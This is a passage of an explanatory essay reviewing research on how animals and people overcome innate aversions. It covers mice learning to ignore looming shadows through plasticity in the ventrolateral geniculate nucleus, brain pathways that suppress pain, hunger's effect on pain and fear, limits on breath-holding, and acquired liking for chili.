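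The cortex seems to contribute little to this. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) used mice genetically altered so that blue light from an optical fibre silences part of the brain while it is on. When they silenced the higher visual areas, parts of the cortex beyond the primary visual cortex, untrained mice ran from the disc as often as before.

Evolution can adjust this circuit. *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, 2025) traced a difference in defensive behaviour between two closely related species of deer mice to the PAG. When both species were shown the same disc, the one that lives in dense vegetation mostly ran, while the one from open fields briefly froze. Suppressing PAG cells in the first species made it start its escape as late as the second.

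Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018) found in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* that freezing and running also depend on partly separate pathways, which start from two groups of cells in the colliculus. Learning might therefore change one response without changing the other.

### Sixteen minutes of harmless shadows

Lenzi and colleagues shut each mouse in one end of a box, behind a wall that hid the shelter, and showed it the disc 24 times, once every 40 seconds. The disc was faint at first, and its contrast with the background gradually increased. Then they removed the wall, gave the mouse seven minutes to explore, and tested it with the disc at full contrast. Untrained mice ran on 125 of 132 trials. The 59 trained mice ran on 6 of 177 trials, and they didn't freeze instead.

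The change lasted at least two weeks, although only four mice were tested that late. It was also specific to the disc. In the same part of the box, trained mice fled from a burst of noise on 92% of trials and untrained mice on 87%. Both groups also retreated about equally often from a live cricket, which mice tend to avoid at first. So the trained mice had not become bolder in general or simply learned that this end of the box was safe.

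The rising contrast was unnecessary. Eight mice that saw only full-contrast discs during training ran on one of 24 test trials. But learning was weaker in mice that had recently run away. Some mice saw three full-contrast discs before training and ran to the shelter every time. If training began within 12 minutes, they ran on 13 of 18 test trials afterwards. If it began a day later, they ran on 4 of 18. Mice trained without the three extra discs ran on 1 of 30. They had seen the fewest discs and learned the most, so repetition alone can't explain the learning.

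These mice saw all 24 harmless discs whether or not they had run beforehand, so missing evidence can't explain this, though it is the usual reason avoidance protects a learned fear. Lenzi and colleagues suggest that running away temporarily makes the escape pathway more excitable, which might keep the mouse from learning.

Housing also affects a mouse's fear. All the mice in these experiments had lived alone for at least two days. Untrained mice housed in a pen of 20 ran on only 58% of trials.

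### Where the brain stores the change

Mederos and colleagues adapted this training and silenced different parts of the brain at different stages.

| Part silenced | When | What the mice did |
|---|---|---|
| Higher visual cortex | Before any training | Ran from the disc as usual |
| Higher visual cortex | During training | Failed to learn, and still ran when tested later |
| Higher visual cortex | After training | Went on ignoring the disc |
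| Ventrolateral geniculate nucleus | After training | Ran from the disc again |

The higher visual cortex is therefore necessary for the learning but not for the resulting behaviour. It was also necessary for learning in a slower version of the training, in which mice could reach the shelter and took several days to stop running.

The ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN) is a small region below the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals. It receives input from both the eye and the visual cortex. Most of its cells are inhibitory, and many of them connect to the colliculus. The higher visual areas connect both to the vLGN and directly to the colliculus, so either route could have been responsible for the learning. Silencing their connections to the vLGN during training prevented learning. Silencing their connections to the colliculus, or the connections from the primary visual cortex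 to the vLGN, had no effect.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because silencing the vLGN might make a trained mouse run even if the memory were somewhere else. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* (Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues, 2021) had shown that silencing the vLGN makes mice more fearful in general. With the vLGN silenced, mice escaped from faint discs, which they often ignore, in 52% of trials, up from 23%.

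Mederos and colleagues targeted the vLGN cells that receive input from the higher visual areas. Activating these cells made untrained mice stop running from the disc. Destroying them before training impaired learning, but destroying the larger group of vLGN cells that receive input from the primary visual cortex did not. The researchers also recorded from the same cells throughout training. The cells that the higher visual areas excite came to respond more strongly to the disc, and still did when the researchers cut off the signals from the cortex. Mice whose cells changed sooner also stopped running sooner.

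The change depends on endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. Before training, other inhibitory cells, probably including neighbours in the vLGN, inhibit the vLGN cells. During training, the vLGN cells receive signals about the disc from the eye and the cortex together, which probably makes them release endocannabinoids. These travel backwards to the incoming inhibitory nerve endings and attach to CB1 receptors there. The nerve endings then release less of their inhibitory transmitter, GABA, and this reduction lasts long afterwards. Because the vLGN cells are now less inhibited, they respond more strongly the next time the disc appears, and they inhibit the colliculus more. The colliculus no longer pushes the PAG over its threshold, and the mouse stays where it is.

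Several experiments support this account. Drugs that blocked either the production of endocannabinoids or the CB1 receptors in the vLGN prevented learning. Blocking endocannabinoid production in untrained mice didn't change how often they ran, so that drug was not simply making mice more afraid. A drug that activated the receptors stopped untrained mice from running for a long time. In brain slices from trained mice, the cells received inhibitory signals less often than in slices from untrained mice, but the signals were just as strong, as would be expected if the nerve endings were releasing GABA less often.

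Research on fear learning usually focuses on regions such as the amygdala, hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. In The Transmitter's *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses*, the neuroscientist Alexander Heimel, who was not involved in the work, called the subthalamic location a big surprise.

The location of the change could explain why trained mice still flee from sounds. Fratzl and colleagues found that activating the vLGN suppressed cells in the colliculus that respond to sights but, on average, had no effect on cells that respond only to sounds. When they activated the vLGN's connections in the colliculus, mice fled from the disc in 30% of trials, down from 71%. Mice fled from a frightening sound in 43% of trials, down from 52%, a difference that could be due to chance.

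After this training, the aversion is suppressed, but the escape circuit is still there. The mouse runs from the disc as soon as the vLGN is silenced and ignores it again once the silencing ends. The circuit may still have weakened somewhat. Silencing the vLGN makes mice run even from faint discs, so it could make up for a weaker response in the colliculus.

### Does the fear come back?

Learned fears that have faded often return with time, in a new place or after a fresh shock. Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, tested whether the fear of the disc also returns. For six days they showed mice expanding discs in rounds of 15, at least three rounds a day, with no shelter in the box. Afterwards the disc no longer caused a significant increase in freezing or hiding. Mice that had spent the same time under a blank screen still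 froze and hid. The trained mice stayed calm in a different room with other walls, textures and smells, and most of the effect was still there three weeks later. A shock without the disc didn't bring the fear back either.

The day after a single session that paired the disc with a shock, the mice froze at the disc again, although they didn't go back to hiding. Recordings from the brain suggest that the old fear had not returned. In untrained mice, the disc set off strong activity in the deep colliculus and the PAG. After six days of exposure that activity was much weaker, and it stayed weak when the freezing returned, apart from a possible partial recovery in the first few seconds. Staining for a protein that active cells produce gave a more mixed result. Overall activity in both regions was back to normal after the shock, but in several parts of these regions, fewer of the cells that had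 responded to the mouse's first disc were active.

The new freezing depended on the hippocampus. Conway and colleagues marked cells in its lower part that were active when a mouse first saw the disc. Silencing these cells did not affect the original fear. After the pairing with shock, silencing them stopped the mice from freezing, but the mice froze again when they saw the disc 90 seconds later without the silencing. A mouse can apparently lose an innate fear and then learn to fear the same thing. Anyone who watched only its behaviour would probably conclude that the original aversion had come back.

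Conway and colleagues argue that the mice learned the new fear easily because they still had a memory of the old one. As evidence, they cite other mice that got the same treatment with a disc that darkened without expanding. This disc had never frightened the mice, and they did not learn to fear it. But mice might connect shocks with expanding discs more readily than with darkening ones, whether or not they remember being afraid. The marked hippocampal cells might also represent what the disc looks like rather than the fear it caused.

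The fear did come back in a study of a different shadow, *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior* (Qi, Treloar and colleagues, 2026). The study used a small disc that sweeps across the screen for four seconds, like a bird passing overhead. Mice usually freeze at this shadow instead of running. One group saw it 130 times in nine minutes while the background brightened from nearly black to white. Another group explored the same box under a blank screen. When tested, the untrained mice froze on 92.5% of trials and the trained mice on 30.1%. The effect lasted for at least a week, whether or not the disc crossed the screen in the same direction as in training.

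The setting, however, made a large difference. The researchers trained mice either in a box with patterned walls or in one with bare walls and bubble wrap on the floor. Mice tested in the other setting froze on 89.0% of trials, almost as often as untrained mice. One group froze on 87% of trials in the new setting, 26% the next day in the training setting, and 85% back in the new setting several days later. Training had suppressed the aversion rather than erased it, and only in the setting where it took place.

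| | Conway and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Disc expanding overhead | Small disc sweeping across |
| Training | Six days, at least 45 discs a day | 130 sweeps in nine minutes |
| Contrast in training | Constant | Rising |
| Measure | Time spent freezing and hiding in the 30 seconds after the disc appeared | Share of trials with a freeze of at least half a second |
| New setting | Another room, with different walls, textures and smells | Same box with different walls and floor |
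| Fear in the new setting | Stayed low | Returned |
| Longest delay tested | Three weeks | One week |

The new setting is unlikely to explain the difference, because Conway and colleagues changed the setting more and saw less fear return. Their measure, a total over 30 seconds, might explain part of it. In the study by Qi and colleagues, freezes in the new setting typically lasted only 1.1 seconds, about half as long as in untrained mice, and one such freeze would hardly show up in a 30-second total. Fear may therefore have returned less completely in the Qi study than its headline result suggests, and Conway and colleagues may have missed some of the fear that returned in theirs.

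The type of shadow might matter too, since running and freezing depend on different pathways. The training might also matter. Qi and colleagues note that habituation, the decline of a response to a repeated stimulus, is tied to a setting in some experiments and not in others, depending partly on the amount and spacing of the training. Six days of exposure might teach a mouse something more general than nine minutes can. But one theory that Qi and colleagues discuss seems to predict the opposite. On this theory, a mouse learns to expect the disc when it is in the box, and it responds less to a disc it expects. Six days in the same box should strengthen that expectation, yet the mice that had six days stayed calm elsewhere.

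Species also differ. Lenzi and colleagues mention pied flycatchers that got used to a dummy owl in one place but reacted to it again in another. Mongolian gerbils seem to learn what a threatening shape looks like rather than where they see it. To find out which difference matters in mice, researchers could test each kind of shadow with each kind of training and score all the animals the same way.

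The comparison with learned fear is also complicated. Mice that had six days of exposure behaved as if the innate fear had gone permanently, since it did not return with time, in a different place or after a fresh shock. But mice that had the shorter training fled again as soon as the vLGN was silenced. Mederos and colleagues did not silence the vLGN in mice that had six days of exposure, so longer exposure may also weaken the escape circuit itself.

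### Running, freezing and hiding

The fear consists of several responses, and they don't all fade together. In *Interpeduncular GABAergic neuron function controls threat processing and innate defensive adaptive learning* (Williams, Snively and colleagues, 2025), 31 mice saw the expanding disc four to seven times a day for three days, with the shelter left open. They gradually froze less and spent less time in the shelter. But they still ran to it as soon and as fast as on the first day, so measuring only running would have missed what they had learned.

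These changes appeared from one day to the next, not within a session, whereas the mice behind the wall learned in sixteen minutes. The open shelter may partly explain the difference. If fleeing interferes with learning, mice that flee from every disc should learn slowly.

Williams and colleagues also found that some of the learning depends on the interpeduncular nucleus, a midbrain area that responds to unpleasant events such as shocks. Its inhibitory cells responded less to the disc over the days. Silencing them on the first day reduced freezing and hiding. When the researchers kept these cells active while the disc appeared on the second and third days, the mice reached the shelter sooner than unstimulated mice.

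Silencing only the cells that connect to the laterodorsal tegmental nucleus instead kept the mice hiding for long periods on all three days, while the comparison mice hid less and less. The interpeduncular nucleus therefore seems to help produce the fear through some of its connections and to help weaken it through others. Most of these experiments used only male mice, and all the mice lived alone, which makes the fear stronger.

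### A fixed module with a learned gate?

In a common view of instinct, a fixed module below the cortex produces the response, and the cortex learns when to suppress it. Results from mice support much of this view. Mice can flee without the higher visual cortex but can't learn to stop fleeing without it, and removing the suppression makes a trained mouse flee again.

The learned part of the gate is in the vLGN, not the cortex. The higher visual cortex guides the learning, but the change stays in the vLGN even without it. Damage to the higher visual cortex late in life should therefore leave a mouse calm about shadows it has already learned to ignore, but make it much harder for the mouse to learn to ignore new ones.

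It is also uncertain how fixed the module is. After six days of exposure, the colliculus responded much less to the disc, perhaps because the vLGN was inhibiting it or because its own cells had changed. *The Superior Colliculus* reports that cells in the deep layers of the colliculus, which respond selectively to expanding shapes, do respond less to familiar ones. If the cells themselves had changed, learning would have removed part of the aversion as well as suppressing the rest. Recording from the colliculus of a trained mouse while silencing its vLGN would help distinguish the two explanations. If the old response came back in full, inhibition would be enough to explain the change. Mederos and colleagues expect that the colliculus and PAG take part in the learning, along with pathways through the amygdala and other regions.

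The cortex is sometimes involved in the innate response too. A flashing light can make a mouse stop moving, and according to *The Mouse Superior Colliculus*, silencing certain cells in the primary visual cortex makes this response much weaker.

The cortex may matter even more in primates. In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) recorded from the colliculus of macaques while temporarily inactivating the part of the thalamus that passes visual signals to the cortex. The colliculus almost stopped responding to what the monkeys saw, although its cells still fired when the monkeys moved their eyes. The experiment didn't test fear, but if a monkey's colliculus also depends on the cortex to detect an approaching shadow, silencing the visual cortex might eliminate the innate response itself, not just the ability to unlearn it.

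## How do people and animals act against pain?

Harmless exposure to shadows can weaken a mouse's fear of them. Burns always do harm, so an animal can't lose its aversion to them this way. To get food on the far side of a hot plate, it has to cross despite the pain.

An animal may feel the pain as strongly as ever but give it less weight than the food. The brain can also weaken the pain signal, so that the same burn hurts less, or a drug can block the signal. In the earlier example, crossing brought food worth +4 and a burn of −5, for a total of −1, so the animal should stay with its scraps, worth +1. Crossing becomes the better choice if the brain reduces the burn to −2, which raises the total to +2, or if a drug removes the pain altogether, which raises it to +4.

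Wiech and Tracey describe an experiment in which Talmi and colleagues scanned people's brains while offering them money that came with a risk of a mild or strong electric shock. The orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that responds to a reward's value, still responded to the money, but less when people expected a stronger shock. The brain seems to value a reward less when pain comes with it. Later scans suggested that the brain does something more complicated than the subtraction in the hot-plate numbers.

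### How the brain turns pain down

The pathway starts in the periaqueductal gray (PAG), the midbrain area that also makes a mouse run from a looming shadow. The PAG receives signals from the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the hypothalamus, and sends signals to the rostral ventromedial medulla (RVM) in the lower brainstem. Nerve fibres run from the RVM to the dorsal horn, the part of the spinal cord that receives pain signals from the body. These fibres can strengthen or weaken the pain signals before they reach the brain.

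In *Shifting the Balance*, Chen and Heinricher (2022) describe two groups of cells in the RVM: OFF-cells, which weaken pain signals, and ON-cells, which strengthen them. The two groups normally take turns firing, so an animal's sensitivity to pain varies slightly from moment to moment. When an experimenter heats an animal's paw, the OFF-cells stop firing a few hundred milliseconds before the animal pulls the paw away, and the ON-cells then fire in a burst. If a drug keeps the OFF-cells firing, the animal may not pull away at all. The pathway therefore controls the withdrawal reflex as well as the pain the animal feels.

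Intense fear activates the OFF-cells, so an injured animal can run from a predator without stopping to tend its wounds. Mild stress, such as a puff of air in a rodent's face, makes pain worse. Eating also reduces reactions to painful stimuli in several species, and the effect disappears when researchers block the RVM. The evidence from people is weaker. Sugar reportedly eases pain in infants, but Chen and Heinricher mention a recent study in which a sweet drink did not reduce pain in adults.

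Other human studies do support the pathway. *A review of descending pain modulation in humans* (D'Souza, Brander-Whittingham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. People given naloxone got less pain relief from a placebo, and their PAG and RVM were less active. Expecting relief therefore seems to make the brain release its own opioids. Brain scans can't show whether ON-cells or OFF-cells are active, though, because the two are mixed together. According to *Descending Pain Modulation Across Pain States* (2026), researchers can still identify these cells reliably only by how they fire, not by any molecule they carry.

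Some painkillers use the same pathway. *Bulbospinal nociceptive ON and OFF cells related neural circuits and transmitters* explains that opioids directly inhibit ON-cells and indirectly make OFF-cells more active. An opioid thus puts the RVM into roughly the same state as intense fear does. A dentist's local anaesthetic instead bypasses the aversion, like the tape over the robot's heat sensor, by stopping the nerves in the jaw from carrying the signal.

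### Does a more important goal reduce pain?

The neuroscientist Howard Fields has proposed a general rule, called the motivation–decision model, for when the brain uses this pathway. The brain suppresses pain when something else matters more to the animal, and amplifies it when the pain matters more. The decision comes before the change in pain, so weaker pain can't be why an animal first steps onto the hot plate, but it could help the animal keep going.

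In *Subjective utility moderates bidirectional effects of conflicting motivations on pain perception* (2017), Becker, Gandhi and colleagues tested the model on 21 people. In half of the 256 trials, participants could take a few cents together with a two-second electric shock to the forearm, or refuse both. In the other half, they could take the shock to avoid losing a few cents. They got what they chose only two-thirds of the time, so they sometimes received a shock they had refused. They rated each shock for pain and unpleasantness on a single scale, without knowing that each person's shocks were equally strong.

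The table compares these ratings with ratings of shocks that people had refused when no money was at stake. The differences are in standard deviations.

| Choice before the shock | About 5 cents at stake | About 13 cents at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Took the shock to win money | 0.73 lower | 0.11 lower |
| Took the shock to avoid a loss | 0.51 lower | Less than 0.05 either way |
| Gave up a win to avoid the shock, but got it anyway | 0.19 higher | Less than 0.05 either way |
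| Accepted a loss to avoid the shock, but got it anyway | 0.23 higher | Less than 0.05 either way |

Accepting a shock to win 5 cents made the shock hurt less, as the model predicts. Accepting one to win 13 cents hardly reduced the pain, although people prioritized the money far more often than they did for 5 cents. The other differences in the 5-cent column, including both increases in pain, could be due to chance. The effects were stronger in people who were more willing to accept pain for money, and people who cared most about avoiding pain showed no effect.

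Becker and colleagues suggest that pain changes only when the choice is difficult, and that 13 cents made it easy. But people took the shock for a small win 22% of the time and refused it for a large one 22% of the time, so by that measure the two choices were equally difficult. Perhaps people who have just taken a shock for 5 cents would rather believe that it didn't hurt much. People also knew that a shock was likely after choosing it, and hoped to avoid it after refusing it. The researchers found no sign that this affected the ratings, but they had only 27 trials to check this with.

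Relief from pain can be a reward too. In *Doubling Your Payoff* (Becker, Gandhi and colleagues, 2015), 35 people bet on a wheel of fortune while a device heated a patch of skin on their forearm. The researchers had first treated the skin with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, so that moderate heat would hurt. A winning bet lowered the temperature by 7 °C. In other trials, the same drop came without any bet. The analysis excluded nine people who hadn't found the heat painful during the game.

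People felt slightly less pain after winning the relief than after simply receiving it, but they found the heat just as unpleasant either way. The difference in pain was 0.23 standard deviations in their ratings, and 0.47 when they adjusted the heat themselves to match what they had felt at the start. When they bet and the wheel stopped on a neutral colour, which left the temperature the same, they rated the pain 1.13 standard deviations higher than in trials without a bet, possibly because they were tense or disappointed.

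A pain's unpleasantness probably matters more to an aversion than its intensity, because an intense sensation that isn't unpleasant gives little reason to avoid it. Wiech and Tracey describe people with pain asymbolia, who react weakly to pain and have little motivation to avoid it. They often have severe injuries, partly because they don't protect themselves after getting hurt. If winning relief lowers the intensity of pain but not its unpleasantness, it may do little to weaken avoidance. Fields's model fits frightened or feeding animals better than it fits people playing for small rewards.

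### Hunger and lasting pain

In 2018 Alhadeff, Betley and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania compared well-fed mice with mice that had not eaten for 24 hours. The hungry mice reacted normally to brief pain but much less to the lasting pain of inflammation, according to Neuroscience News' *Being Hungry Turns Off Perception of Chronic Pain*. They behaved much like mice given an anti-inflammatory painkiller.

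The hungry mice also didn't avoid a place where they had been in inflammatory pain, while the well-fed mice did. Suppressing pain may therefore affect later behaviour too, because an animal that hardly feels the pain has less reason to learn an aversion to the place where it was hurt.

The researchers traced the effect to about 300 AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal is hungry. These 300 connect to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay for pain signals in the brainstem, and release neuropeptide Y (NPY) there. When the researchers activated these cells, inflammatory pain subsided. When they blocked the receptors for NPY, the pain returned in hungry mice.

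The same laboratory has since found that thirst and fear also reduce lasting pain. According to Penn Today, the researchers recorded from cells in the parabrachial nucleus that carry Y1, a type of NPY receptor. These cells fire steadily during lasting pain, even when the outward signs of pain have faded. NPY quiets them when the animal has a more urgent need.

Hunger can reduce fear as well. In *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation*, Dodt, Widdershooven and colleagues (2024) studied an area of the mouse brain that receives signals from both the AgRP neurons and the amygdala. Stimulating the connections from the AgRP neurons makes mice eat, and stimulating those from the amygdala makes them stop. After a night without food, the AgRP neurons had working connections to about 12% of the cells tested, up from 4.5%, and the connections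 from the amygdala had weakened. Mice that couldn't make NPY didn't show these changes, and hunger didn't make them eat more in a place that made them anxious.

Nobody trained these mice to ignore pain or fear when they were hungry. The ability is innate, like the loss of pain while fleeing. Evolution has given animals both aversions and mechanisms that weaken those aversions in certain conditions, so an animal that acts against an aversion has not necessarily learned to do so. Learning can still determine when those mechanisms act. For example, people have to learn what money is worth, and probably that a pill is likely to help.

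### When pain wins

Pain can stop a hungry animal from eating. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* (2021), Phua, Tan and colleagues tested mice that had gone without food for about a day. To reach liquid food at one end of a box, the mice had to cross a metal grid that could give continuous electric shocks. The rest of the floor was safe. With the current off, the mice quickly crossed the grid and ate. A mild current of 0.12 milliamps almost completely stopped them from eating during the 15-minute test.

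With the mild current, the mice kept stepping towards the grid and backing away again, but at 0.7 milliamps they mostly stayed well away from it. They ate about equally little in both cases, so measuring only food intake would have missed this difference in behaviour.

Pain signals from the parabrachial nucleus suppress feeding and drive escape through largely separate cells. When Phua and colleagues quieted the cells that connect to the lateral hypothalamus, mice ate more despite mild shocks, but their paws were just as sensitive to touch and they still tried to escape stronger shocks. Quieting the cells that connect to the amygdala instead weakened their attempts to escape but didn't make them eat more. Buprenorphine, an opioid painkiller, didn't restore the mice's appetite or stop the cells that connect to the hypothalamus from responding to shocks, so reducing pain with a drug doesn't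 always remove its influence on a decision.

The mice in both laboratories had gone without food for about a day, yet their hunger suppressed the pain of inflammation but didn't overcome their avoidance of a mild shock. One likely reason is that a mouse can end a shock by stepping off the grid but can't escape the pain of an inflamed paw. *How Accurate Appraisal of Behavioral Costs and Benefits Guides Adaptive Pain Coping* (Gandhi, Morrison and Schweinhardt, 2017) describes other cases in which inescapable pain left the desire for rewards intact or even increased it. Injured rats spent more time than healthy ones near food in the middle of an open arena, and people in pain reacted faster than usual when they could win a large sum. But lasting pain can also reduce appetite, and *Distinct CaMKII neurons in anterior cingulate cortex regulate anxiety-like behavior* (2026) traces part of this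 effect during inflammation to a circuit in the cortex.

A burn from a hot plate is brief and escapable, like a shock from the grid, so hunger probably wouldn't make the first step onto the plate hurt less. A starving animal that crosses is more likely to feel the burn in full and keep going because it badly needs the food. The pain might ease once it starts eating.

### Enduring pain on purpose

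People can also endure pain for a benefit they expect much later. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a dental patient, who could leave but stays for the sake of healthy teeth. The patient may also remember that the last treatment did no harm and know that an anaesthetic is available.

Athletes who play on with an injury make a similar choice. Becker and colleagues point out that, under Fields's model, a sprained ankle should feel different to a player who badly wants to win the match than to one who doesn't much care. Seeing someone play on doesn't confirm this prediction, because the player may feel less pain than usual or may feel the full pain and think the match is worth it.

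Holding back a reflex raises the same problem. A cook who picks up a dish that is too hot may carry it to the table instead of dropping it. The withdrawal reflex runs through the spinal cord, where the RVM can weaken the incoming pain signal, so the cook might keep hold of the dish because it hurts less. The brain could also act on the neurons that move the hand and leave the pain unchanged. To distinguish these two explanations, an experimenter would have to measure the pain as well as the movement, and compare it with the pain of an equally hot object that the cook had no reason to hold.

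### Does it get easier?

In the short run, pain tends to get worse with repetition. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, people's skin became more sensitive during each trial. In trials where the heat stayed constant, they set it 0.8 °C lower, on average, to match how it had felt at the start. Chen and Heinricher explain that the ON-cells' burst can also make an animal react more readily to further pain for seconds or minutes.

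Suppressing pain for longer doesn't seem to erase it either. After an injury, animals often stop showing signs of pain, but a drug that blocks opioids can bring the signs back. The spinal cord had remained oversensitive while signals from the brain suppressed the pain. Similarly, some animals with damaged nerves had never become unusually sensitive to touch, but they did when the RVM, a region of the brainstem, was blocked. They also came to avoid the place where they had been when it was blocked.

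Avoidance of pain can weaken even when there is little reason to think it hurts less. In experiments that began in the 1960s, animals received shocks they could not stop. Hours later, in a different place, they failed to learn to escape shocks they could have stopped. Psychologists called this learned helplessness, on the theory that the animals had learned that their actions made no difference. The shocks presumably still hurt, so the animals had lost confidence in escape rather than their aversion to pain. Somebody who chooses to endure pain has more control and might instead learn, for example, that the pain is bearable and soon over.

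None of these experiments followed people who repeatedly chose the same pain. A direct test would pay people to hold something painfully hot every day for several weeks, then lower the payment and see when they refuse. If the lowest payment they accepted had not changed over those weeks, the aversion would be as strong as before. If it had fallen, the researchers would need to find out whether the heat hurt less or people had become less afraid of it.

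The pain of a burn would probably survive lifetime learning, since it works like a penalty in the reward function, whereas fear of the burn is more like a value estimate.

### Holding your breath

People can learn to hold their breath longer with practice, but almost everybody has to breathe long before they would lose consciousness. *Mechanisms of sympathetic regulation during Apnea* describes two phases. In the first, it is easy to suppress the urge to breathe. In the second, the diaphragm starts to contract by itself, and the person struggles to keep their airway closed until they can't and take a breath.

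Researchers differ on how voluntary that last step is. *Factors Affecting Voluntary Breath-Holding Duration and Breaking Point in Young Adults* (Marwah, Alsulami and colleagues, 2024) defines the breaking point as an involuntary act that prevents unconsciousness. Others call only the contractions involuntary and treat the breath that ends the hold as the point where willpower fails. According to *Wavelet Analysis of Respiratory Muscle sEMG Signals during the Physiological Breakpoint*, only highly trained breath-holders hold their breath until they lose consciousness, and the exact mechanism that stops everyone else is still unclear.

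Rising carbon dioxide in the blood increases the urge to breathe, but *Large Lung Volumes Delay the Onset of the Physiological Breaking Point* found no fixed level at which people holding their breath gave up. Full lungs helped people hold out longer, probably because stretch receptors in the lungs send signals that inhibit the urge. *Prior oxygenation, but not chemoreflex responsiveness, determines breath‐hold duration during voluntary apnea* found that people who started with more oxygen lasted longer. How strongly their breathing reacted to changes in oxygen and carbon dioxide didn't predict how long they lasted.

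The breathing muscles seem to matter too. The same paper describes experiments in which Campbell and colleagues paralysed two volunteers except for one arm. The volunteers signalled with the free hand when they could no longer bear going without a breath, and they lasted two to three times as long as usual. Much of the distress may therefore come from contractions of these muscles, or from the lack of the normal feedback that follows a breath. Two people are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

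The mind also has some influence on breath-holding. In *Manipulating the perception of time affects voluntary breath‐holding duration*, researchers changed how quickly time seemed to pass, which changed both how long people held their breath and when the involuntary movements began.

Practice can lengthen the time people hold their breath without removing the body's response. In the experiments on lung volume, people who had held their breath before lasted longer, but their heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and carbon dioxide responded much as before. They seem to have become better at overriding the urge to breathe. Practice may also delay the urge by prolonging the easy phase that comes before it.

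The urge to breathe is hard to override because it keeps growing. Unlike the fixed penalty for a burn, a penalty that grows without limit eventually outweighs any fixed reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the urge doubled every ten seconds. Making the reward a thousand times larger would then prolong a breath-hold by only about 100 seconds.

People can still interfere with the urge to breathe. *Enhanced Deep-Inspiration Breath Hold Superior to High-Frequency Percussive Ventilation*, a study of breath-holding during lung cancer treatment, explains that breathing hard beforehand lowers the starting level of carbon dioxide and so delays the point at which a person has to breathe. This partly bypasses the aversion, but the body still uses up its oxygen, so a swimmer who does this may faint underwater before the urge becomes unbearable.

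## Can an innate aversion turn into a liking?

Many people who at first dislike the burn of chili pepper come to enjoy the burn itself, whereas people who endure pain for a reward usually go on disliking the pain. The psychologist Paul Rozin began studying this change in the 1970s in a village near Oaxaca, Mexico, where almost everyone over the age of five or six liked chili. The village's dogs and pigs also ate chili every day in leftovers. According to WHYY's *What's really behind our love of spicy food?*, when Rozin let these animals choose between food with chili and food without it, they always ate the plain food first, so eating chili every day hadn't made them like it.

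### Eleven months of chili

In 1979 Rozin, Gruss and Berk reported several attempts to make laboratory rats like chili. Some rats had it in all their food from birth, for up to 11 months. Others got it in slowly rising amounts, or had training meant to teach them that chili-flavoured food was safe. None of this produced a reliable preference. The researchers had more success when they made rats deficient in a vitamin and then let them recover after eating chili-flavoured food. Seven such pairings weakened the aversion, but that falls short of a liking.

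Seven pairings may have had more effect than 11 months of exposure because they gave the rats something to compare. A rat that eats chili in every meal never learns what a meal without it is like, so it has no reason to credit the chili with ending its hunger, whereas a rat that recovers after eating one distinctive food has a reason to value that flavour. Comparison can't be the full explanation, though, because the safety training also gave the rats information about chili and had no reliable effect.

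### Does the burn wear off?

The capsaicin in chili acts on TRPV1, a receptor on pain-sensing nerve cells that normally responds to heat, so the nerves react as if the mouth had become hotter. If years of eating chili dulled these receptors, people who seemed to have overcome the aversion would just be feeling less of the burn. They would have bypassed the aversion, like the robot with tape over its heat sensor. Khedkar's *Why Do Some People Like Spicy Food?* mentions that people who often eat chili may lose some sensitivity to it.

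A loss of sensitivity doesn't explain why people come to like chili. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, interviewed, observed and tested people in Mexico and the United States, and found that those who like chili still feel the irritation and like the same sensation that puts others off. When chili likers in both countries tried a series of increasingly hot crackers, many most enjoyed a level just below the one they found unpleasant. Reduced sensitivity might let someone tolerate a hotter cracker, but it wouldn't give them a reason to choose it over a mild one. Rozin's group later found evidence that people don't become desensitised as they acquire the liking.

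### Good food, relief and company

Eating chili usually comes with other pleasures, such as more flavor in bland food, a full stomach, and sometimes the company of friends. Rozin and Schiller suggest that the burn could become pleasant by association with any of these. The village animals are a problem for the simplest version of this idea, because their chili also came with food and a full stomach.

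Relief as an explanation for the liking has the same problem. The neuroscientist Ranier Gutierrez, quoted by Khedkar, points out that the end of pain is rewarding, but the burn also fades for dogs and rats, and they don't come to like it. Rozin adds that people enjoy the burn while it is happening, before any relief.

Contact with other rats is a better candidate, because it can change what rats eat. Galef (1989), in *Enduring social enhancement of rats' preferences for the palatable and the piquant*, let rats spend time with another rat that had just eaten one of two about equally palatable foods. After eight half-hour meetings, the rats preferred that food for more than a month. Exposure to the food without the other rat was not enough. In later experiments, Galef found that a single half-hour meeting could have an effect lasting at least a month.

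Social influence can also counteract an aversion. In Galef's *Individual differences in responses of Norway rats to social induction* (1993), 36 rats each met a rat that had eaten food flavoured with cayenne pepper, which rats find unpalatable. Some of the 36 then ate substantial amounts of it, and others didn't. Each had also learned an aversion to a pleasant food, and meeting a rat that had eaten that food had similarly mixed results. The rats that ate the cayenne food weren't consistently the ones that ate the other food, so no group was generally more susceptible to social influence.

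A rat that eats cayenne after such a meeting may only have learned that the food is safe. It could still dislike the burn as much as before but eat anyway because the aversion is outweighed. Other experiments suggest that socially learned preferences don't last as long when they conflict with a preference the animal already had. The rat would show a real liking only if it kept choosing the hot food over equally nourishing plain food.

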